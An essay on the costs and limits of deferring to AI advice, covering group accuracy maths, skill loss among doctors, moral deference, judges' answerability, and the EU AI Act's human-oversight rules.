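Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time.

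Now suppose they all defer to one adviser who is right 90% of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90% because all 101 votes now depend on the same opinion. If the adviser is right 99% of the time, the group does slightly better by deferring.

The group can also lose most of its advantage when only some of its members copy. With the 90% adviser, the results are:

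| People who copy | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

A little copying helps because the adviser deserves more than one vote. When errors are independent, the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is proportional to ln(p / (1 − p)). The adviser should therefore count for as much as

ln(0.9 / 0.1) / ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 5.4

ordinary people. If five people copy, the adviser gets roughly that weight. If 30 do, the other 71 can hardly ever outvote a mistake. No single person can see this happening, since each of them is right to think that copying makes her own answer more accurate.

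The example depends on a vote or something like one. If 101 doctors each treat their own patients and never compare opinions, there is no majority decision for copying to make less accurate, so they should copy the better adviser. But they would then make the same mistakes, and a second opinion from another of these doctors would no longer catch them.

The argument also depends on people having been independent to begin with. Suppose that on one question in ten, something misleads most people, so each person is right only 40% of the time. On the other questions, each is right about 62% of the time. Each person is still right on 60% of questions overall, but the majority gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong and is right only about 90% of the time overall. Deferring to the 90% adviser therefore does not make the group less accurate. People who read the same newspapers and trained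 at the same schools may be closer to this case than to the first one.

The puzzles used by Shaw and Nave are misleading in this way. If all of them were equally hard, a majority of 101 unaided people, each right 45.8% of the time, would be right on only about 20% of them. If all 101 people could consult the same chatbot, each would be right 71.0% of the time when its advice was right, and the majority would almost always be right. When its advice was wrong, each would be right 31.5% of the time, and the majority would almost never be right. The group would be about as accurate as the chatbot, even though its members consult it about half of the time. With a good chatbot that would be a big improvement, but the vote would no longer be a check on the chatbot's advice.

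Using several models would help more if they made different mistakes, but studies described earlier found that models often choose the same wrong answer, even when different companies made them. Marcoccia and colleagues report an exception. Their hardest film question was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, and the answer is a 2008 Toyota Aygo. ChatGPT answered that she drives a scooter, Claude a Toyota Auris and Step 3.5 Flash a Fiat 500, while Gemini answered that she has no car of her own. Anyone who asked two of them would have had reason to say "I don't know". But this is a single question, which the researchers chose because the answer hardly appears online. When many websites repeat the same mistake, models trained on them are more likely to give the same wrong answer.

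### Remedies

Rewarding accuracy has the best evidence behind it. In the film experiments, it raised the share of right answers among people with AI by five to seven percentage points, though they remained well below people without AI. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and immediately told them whether they were right. People then overruled 42% of the wrong advice they had asked for, up from 20%, and followed slightly more of the right advice, so they hadn't just become more suspicious. But with wrong advice available, they still got only 45.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few jobs offer feedback that quickly.

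Both letters about the Polish study recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, but neither cites a trial showing that this preserves skill. The Polish doctors were already working without AI in almost half of their examinations. If the decline in their performance was real, that much practice didn't prevent it, and if it wasn't, the practice may be unnecessary. Van de Sande and colleagues also suggest measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, which would cost a hospital little and show whether its doctors are losing skill.

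Teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not stop them from being misled by it. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

Giving people different models can restore some of what the voting group lost. Suppose the 101 people split into three groups of about equal size, and each group defers to a different adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, at least two of them are right, and so the majority is, with probability

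0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

That is nearly as good as 101 independent people. If all three advisers share half of their errors, the figure falls to about 94%. So a hospital would need to measure how often the models fail on the same cases before paying for a second one.

People can also answer before they see the advice. Sánchez favours doctors forming their own hypotheses before consulting a system, but treats the benefits as not yet estimated. Answering first doesn't guarantee a good final decision. In four of the seven medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians answered first and their final decisions still didn't beat both their first answers and the AI's.

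Having the doctor read the scan before she sees the system's answer has one benefit that needs no experiment to establish. The hospital can record her independent reading and keep it even if she then changes her mind. It can compare that reading with the system's, send disagreements to a colleague, and check years later which was right. But it has to pay for her time on every scan, including the great majority on which she and the system agree.

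## What human judgement is worth when it adds no accuracy

Suppose the hospital compares years of the doctor's independent readings with what happened to her patients. It finds that the system is right more often than she is, and that no way of combining their answers is now more accurate than the system alone. Thomas A. Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, takes up this case in *The Death of Judgment?*, an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). He notes that most discussions of AI in decision-making are about machines that make mistakes.

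Smith accepts that deferring to a reliably better machine is often rational, but he gives two reasons to preserve human judgement anyway. The first is that taking part in a decision about one's own life may be valuable to the person making it. The second is that when an official decides about someone else's life, that person has a claim to a decision from an office that is accountable for it.

### How sound decisions can add up to a loss

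Smith also worries that people may lose the abilities that meaningful human control depends on if they defer to machines throughout their careers, in institutions that demand reasons only from those who depart from the machine's recommendation. The evidence of skill loss among doctors is still inconclusive.

Small losses that are each worth accepting are usually worth accepting in total. If the benefit of following the machine on one scan outweighs the lost practice, and every scan is alike, then the same is true for 2,000 scans. This reasoning can fail when people share the benefit of a skill. Suppose a hospital has 20 doctors and needs three who can read scans unaided in case the system fails. Each doctor can correctly reason that it makes no difference if she stops practising, as long as enough others continue. If all 20 reason this way and stop, the hospital will have no one who can read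 scans unaided.

Kant's classic warning against letting others think for you doesn't cover cases where your own judgement adds no accuracy. In 1784, *An Answer to the Question* defined immaturity as the inability to use your own understanding without someone else's guidance, and called it self-incurred when it comes from a lack of courage rather than a lack of understanding. Kant's examples were people who let a book understand for them, a spiritual adviser act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. His remedy was to tell them to have the courage to think for themselves.

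Smith replies that urging people to think for themselves won't end the new dependence, because it comes from a series of decisions that were each sound. That seems right. A doctor who follows a better system isn't a coward, and urging her to be brave would only lead her to misread more scans. Kant's account of what dependence leads to fits better. He thought that people who had never been allowed to try became "really incapable" of using their own understanding, at least for a while. But he expected them to learn from their mistakes, as people learn to walk after a few falls, and a doctor's mistakes hurt her patients.

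Smith concludes that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design. The hospital's solution might be a rota in which three doctors each read 200 scans a year before seeing the system's answers. At five minutes a scan, this would take 50 hours a year in all. The hospital could still follow the system every time, so no patient would be worse off. If it acted on the doctors' readings instead, and they were right 70% of the time against the system's 95%, it would make about 150 more mistakes a year. People can practise judging without making the final decision, although nobody has shown that this works as well as practice in which their judgement decides the outcome.

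Institutions can also discourage judgement without meaning to. Karnow, a judge in San Francisco, described a report that judges in China had to consult an AI system on every case and justify in writing any departure from its suggestion. Guidance that China's top court published in December 2022 lets judges decline the AI's help, but the reported rule is a good example of the one-sided demand that worries Smith. Suppose a judge disagrees with the system in six of her 40 cases a month, and each justification takes half a day. Disagreeing adds three days to her monthly work, so she will probably accept some suggestions she doubts. Her falling rate of disagreement will then look like evidence that the system is improving. A court could reduce this bias by also requiring written reasons for a random sample of the cases where she agreed.

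### Running your own life

Smith treats the value of taking part as a reason that a person may weigh for herself in her own affairs, and she may give it no weight at all. Few people would feel they had lost anything if a machine filled in their tax returns, but people do crosswords for the sake of solving them. Understanding can matter in the same way, as it does to mathematicians who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

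Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out the opposing case. People eat and drink too much and fall in and out of love. If they report better health, careers and relationships when algorithms guide them, then on a utilitarian view a preference for autonomy is just a bias. This is a good argument about means, since someone who wants to drink less, and would succeed by following a machine's advice, has a strong reason to follow it. It is a much weaker argument about ends, because it assumes that people want what the reports of satisfaction measure.

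Suppose a patient who plays the trumpet for a living turns out to have lung cancer. The system estimates that surgery would give her an 80% chance of living for five more years but would end her career. Radiotherapy would give her a 70% chance and let her go on playing. Let c be the share of those years' value that she would lose by having to stop. Surgery is better for her if

0.8 × (1 − c) > 0.7

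which means that c must be below 12.5%. The system can supply both survival chances and work out the threshold, but nothing on the scan determines c.

The system might still be able to predict c from her letters and past choices, perhaps better than she could. It might also have data showing that most musicians who had to stop playing were content again two years later. She should want to hear this, since people often misjudge how they will feel. But surgery might make her someone who doesn't miss the trumpet, while radiotherapy might leave her someone who couldn't imagine life without it. If she would be glad of either choice afterwards, she can't decide which person to become from a forecast of her feelings, even a perfect one.

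Someone who believes in objective truths about what is worth wanting can reply that a better reasoner might know those truths too. Philosophers have long debated a version of this argument under the name of moral deference.

### Deferring about right and wrong

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Many people who happily rely on the map feel that there would be something wrong with relying on the moral app. Howell thinks the feeling survives even if moral truths are objective and some people know a lot of them. He separates several kinds of deference, which seem to him increasingly troubling:

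| Kind of deference | What the adviser supplies |
|---|---|
| Empirical | Facts that bear on the question, such as whether an animal can suffer |
| Derivative | A judgement about how your own values apply to the case |
| Foundational | A value that you didn't hold before |

His example of derivative deference is someone who asks a priest whether to lie when his parents ask if they were good parents. He already values both honesty and honouring his parents, and wants help weighing them. If the trumpeter tells the system how much playing matters to her and it recommends radiotherapy, her deference is derivative. Her deference is foundational if the system tells her that no career is worth a ten-point risk of death and she simply accepts this. A bare recommendation of "surgery" could come from either process, so she should ask which value of c the system used and change it if it isn't hers.

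*Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) argues that moral deference falls short of an ideal because it passes on conclusions without understanding. Hills treats understanding why something is wrong as a set of abilities: following an explanation, giving one in your own words, drawing the right conclusion from the reasons, and doing much the same in similar cases. People acquire these abilities mainly by practice. Hills also thinks that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth.

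Howell places the fault in the person rather than in the act of deferring. Someone who takes a moral belief from an app may lack the feelings and motives that normally go with it, and the belief may not connect with any of her other beliefs. Hills answers that intuitive beliefs can be just as isolated, and that a borrowed belief can be the first step towards a better outlook.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that there is any special problem with relying on moral testimony. She gives ordinary examples, such as an engaged couple who ask a friend whether it would be fair to ask the richer parents to pay more for the wedding. The couple have a stake in the answer, so the friend is better placed to judge. Some people are also more practised at recognising particular wrongs, a skill Sliwa compares to reading X-rays. Critics of deference prefer stranger examples, like a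 man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa argues that this case is disturbing because the man doesn't know the answer, and that, given that he doesn't know, it is a very good thing that he asks.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes required. If a machine were right about 95% of moral questions and you were right about 70%, deciding for yourself would raise your risk of acting wrongly from 5% to 30%. Accepting that increase to give your actions more moral worth would often mean putting other people at greater risk of being wronged for the sake of your own character. Hills's view is compatible with this, since she thinks trusting moral testimony is less than ideal but not always unacceptable,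 and that some people would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told.

But nobody knows how to establish the 95%. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, explained the difficulty in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. She thinks moral deference is in principle no more problematic than deference about physics, but that it's harder to find the experts. You can check a weather app by going outside, and you can judge a cobbler by wearing the shoes. If the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree, you can only use your own moral judgement to decide which is more reliable, and that isn't an independent check.

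Howell doesn't find this decisive. People trust scientists whose records they have never checked, and someone could test an adviser on moral questions she can judge, then defer to it on harder ones. Such a test could mislead her, though, just as Go programs' superb records against ordinary opponents didn't show how they would handle unusual positions. McGrath herself thinks morality differs from other subjects in this respect only by degree, and that the difference could shrink if moral philosophers all came to agree. With AI, though, their agreement would be good evidence only if the system couldn't have persuaded them of something false just as easily.

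The trumpeter therefore has better grounds for trusting the system about her chances of survival than about the worth of her career, because people can test claims about survival against outcomes. She can want to judge the worth of her career herself without believing that she is good at judging it.

### A decision that somebody answers for

When an official decides for someone else, however, the claim to human judgement belongs to the person affected, not to the official, according to Smith. A judge has no right to impose a less accurate decision on a litigant just because she enjoys judging or wants to keep her skills sharp.

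The litigant can claim answerability, which is an official's duty to give the reasons for a decision and stand behind them. Suppose a court takes a child away from her father on a system's advice, and the advice is right. If the judge is answerable, the father can ask why, point out what the judge overlooked, appeal, and complain if the judge ignored the evidence. He can also get reasons from a system, but it can't lose a job or feel ashamed of a careless decision.

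*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it was right. The paper's reason is that respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision.

Others think the quality of the decision is what counts. Volokh (2019) would accept an AI judge whose opinions were good enough, even though they didn't come from human judgement. *Mere Machines* (Showalter, 2026) argues that a machine that consistently reached correct decisions and wrote well-reasoned opinions would be the ideal judge as America's founders understood the role. Showalter stresses that this is a theoretical claim about a hypothetical machine. Such a judge would give the father reasons for its decision, and he could perhaps appeal to another one. He would lose only a person who takes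 responsibility for those reasons. That is a real loss, but he would probably accept it if the human judge were much more likely to take his daughter away by mistake.

Lawyers know one form of this reply as the Better Decision Argument, which holds that people are owed a better decision, not a human one. Cox (2026) doubts both this argument and a common defence of human judges, that they can explain themselves. Cox notes that judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, so their explanations may be less solid than defenders assume. Frazier and Cox (2026), a conversation between two legal scholars, also discusses how a right to a better decision depends on knowing what "better" means. If the question is whether the father hit his daughter, the better decision is the accurate one. But if the question is whether a loving but chaotic home is worse for her than a calm foster home, people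 disagree about what would count as getting it right, so nobody could have shown that the machine was more accurate on that part of the case.

### Adopting an analysis or signing it

Smith says a judge must work through the machine's analysis and adopt its reasons as her own, not merely sign it. He thinks this resolves the apparent conflict between accuracy and judicial independence, because she can then reach the more accurate result and still take responsibility for it.

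How much work this takes is debatable. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik (2026), a retired judge, argues that judges must personally read the key pleadings and evidence, assess the law and the witnesses' credibility, and reason through and write the essential parts of their decisions. A less demanding test would be whether the judge could answer the father's best objection without going back to the system. If she could tell him only that the system is usually right, she has done no more than sign the decision.

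The reasons she adopts need not be the ones that led the system to its answer, as long as they justify the decision. By adopting them, she becomes answerable to the father, but she doesn't give him a reliable second opinion. If the system is very persuasive, her agreement adds little evidence that its answer is right.

The conflict also returns whenever the judge tries to adopt the machine's analysis and can't. In the earlier example, where the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 70%, they disagree in 320 of 1,000 cases, and the machine is right in 89% of those. Suppose the analysis convinces the judge in 280 of the 320, and she is equally likely to stay unconvinced whether it is right or wrong. In the other 40, she will be right about 4 times if she follows her own view and about 36 times if she signs the machine's decision. Refusing to sign therefore means about 31 fewer correct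 decisions. Asking a second judge to look at those 40 cases might reduce that number, but some litigants will still have to go without either the more accurate decision or one that a judge can answer for.

### Who chooses the questions

A judge may take great care in adopting an analysis and still miss what matters, because a system that prepares the record can determine which questions come before her. Smith warns that a review based on outcomes can't detect this.

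Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent. The tenant's 300-page file includes a few pages of letters complaining about mould. An AI system produces a summary of the file and two questions for the judge: was the rent unpaid, and did the landlord give proper notice? She reads the evidence on both points, answers yes to both and writes her own reasons. An appeal court with the same summary agrees. Every answer is correct, but nobody has asked whether the landlord's failure to make repairs excused some of the debt. The judge would still get a perfect score in an audit that compared her answers with the right ones.

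Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* raises a related concern, that persuasive AI analysis can make a judge see fewer options than she has. It acknowledges that a lawyer's forceful brief can do this too, but answers that people tend to grant machines more authority. In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people followed advice more closely when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Those experiments are old now, and a simpler difference is that briefs normally come from both sides, so each lawyer has a reason to raise what the other left out, whereas a single AI system may prepare the record for everybody.

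Courts could protect against this fairly easily. They could let each party state, in their own words, the questions they want answered, and show the judge those statements before any summary. They could also have someone list the issues in a random sample of complete files without seeing the summaries, then compare that list with the issues in the summaries. Neither measure requires people to answer the questions better than the machine does.

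### Knowing better and being in charge

When a government acts on a machine's advice, everyone subject to the decision, not only the person affected, can ask what gives the government the right to rule them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to think that knowing better entitles someone to be in charge.

Estlund grants that some people know better, but he argues that a justification of political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He thinks people can reasonably object to any proposed set of expert rulers. They may suspect, for example, that the best-educated citizens share biases nobody has yet identified. The objection applies at least as well to an AI system whose developer chose its training and whose goals nobody can fully inspect.

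Accuracy still matters on this view. Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance, so a coin toss wouldn't be enough, even though it would treat everyone equally. If he is right, people should look for the most accurate procedure among those that everyone could reasonably accept. A system with a long public record of reading lung scans might well qualify as an adviser, but there would be many more reasonable objections to a system for deciding how much a country should spend on the old and how much on the young.

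A legislature could appoint a machine, as the town appointed its fire chief. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) explains why this might not be enough. "Algocracy" is Danaher's word for government by algorithm. He argues that good results don't make a public decision legitimate unless people can also take part in it and understand it. As governments rely more on opaque systems, fewer people can do either. Danaher considers resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, such as human oversight or tools that help people follow the reasoning, but he doubts that any of these is an easy solution.

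Kant offers a useful test, even though his account of immaturity doesn't fit this case. He thought a people might accept a fixed religious order for a short time while waiting for something better, but that no generation could bind the next to doctrines it was forbidden to question. By the same standard, a legislature could give a machine some power for five years, as long as people could really refuse to renew it. If they had lost the ability to judge the machine's performance, they might have to rely on its own assessment when deciding whether to renew.

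To refuse the machine, citizens would need to be able to compare its results with what they wanted, notice questions its results left out, and run the service some other way if they turned it off. They wouldn't need to do the job as well as the machine does. These abilities are narrower than those the machine replaced, and a state can decide to pay for them.

### Oversight that does something

European law requires human oversight of many AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people doing this must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

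- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

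None of these duties applies yet. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including helping judges to research and apply the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

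Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. When human judgement adds no accuracy, overriding the machine doesn't make anyone healthier or safer, so only the protection of rights can justify oversight. Yet Article 14 covers what overseers can do to the system and doesn't make them answerable to the people affected, though Article 86 gives some of those people a right to an explanation. A judge who had a working stop button and knew about over-reliance could satisfy Article 14 while signing every decision the machine proposed.

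It is hard to tell from results whether an overseer is doing anything. Suppose she notices one in five of a system's mistakes and never overrules a right answer. If the system is right 95% of the time, she catches ten mistakes in every 1,000 cases. If it is right 99.9% of the time, she catches one in every 5,000. At that higher accuracy, someone who checked a year's work of 1,000 cases would usually find no catches, just as he would if she had clicked "approve" without looking. Smith expects the benefits of human judgement to become harder to measure as machines improve, and this is one way that can happen. But the benefits also become smaller in this example, so defenders of oversight can't treat missing evidence as support for their view.

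The rate of overrides doesn't help much either, since someone who overruled 2% of cases at random would appear to be reviewing them. A better method is to add 50 old cases with deliberately wrong recommendations to a judge's practice files each year and count how many she catches. If she can catch one error in five, she should find about ten, while a judge who approved everything would find none. To test answerability, the court could pick some of her real decisions at random and ask her to defend them to another judge without the system's help. If she has only three minutes for each file, or if her superiors mark her down for disagreeing, she will probably fail both tests however conscientious she is.

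### Who may accept the price

A veto that people really use will sometimes defeat a correct decision. Suppose 10,000 people stand trial, of whom 8,000 are guilty, and a system reaches the wrong verdict for 1% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent. A judge overrules 2% of its verdicts but is no better than chance at choosing which. The results depend on what her veto allows:

| Judge's power | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
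|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| Can overrule any verdict | 59 | 237 |
| Can only turn a conviction into an acquittal | 20 | 238 |

The unrestricted veto almost triples the number of wrongful convictions. It is very hard to see how a judge could justify this to the 39 additional innocent people convicted by telling them that somebody had taken responsibility for their cases. The claim to a decision that someone answers for was supposed to be theirs, and most would surely have given it up for an acquittal.

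Under the one-way veto, nobody goes to prison unless a judge endorses the conviction, and no additional innocent person is convicted. However, about 158 more guilty people go free, and some of them may hurt others. A single judge has no right to accept that on everyone's behalf, but a legislature arguably does, because legal systems already let some guilty people go free by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, and voters can change the rule if they think it does too much harm.

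In a civil case, a veto may not be safe in either direction, since a mistake in favour of the landlord is a mistake against the tenant. But if the claim to an answerable decision belongs to the litigants, they should be able to waive it. A court could offer them a decision by the more accurate system whenever both agree, and keep a judge for those who refuse. Their choices would also show how much people value an answerable decision when they bear the extra risk of error themselves, provided that the court told them the error rates of both the system and the judge and didn't make the judge much slower or more expensive.

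Doctors can usually ask the person who bears the risk. A doctor can't expose her patient to a higher risk of an undetected cancer just to keep exercising her own judgement. If she thinks the shadow is harmless but the system recommends a biopsy, and the system alone has a better record than any combination of the two assessments, she should recommend the biopsy. The patient can still refuse it, even if the doctor thinks he is making a mistake and the system's output supports her.
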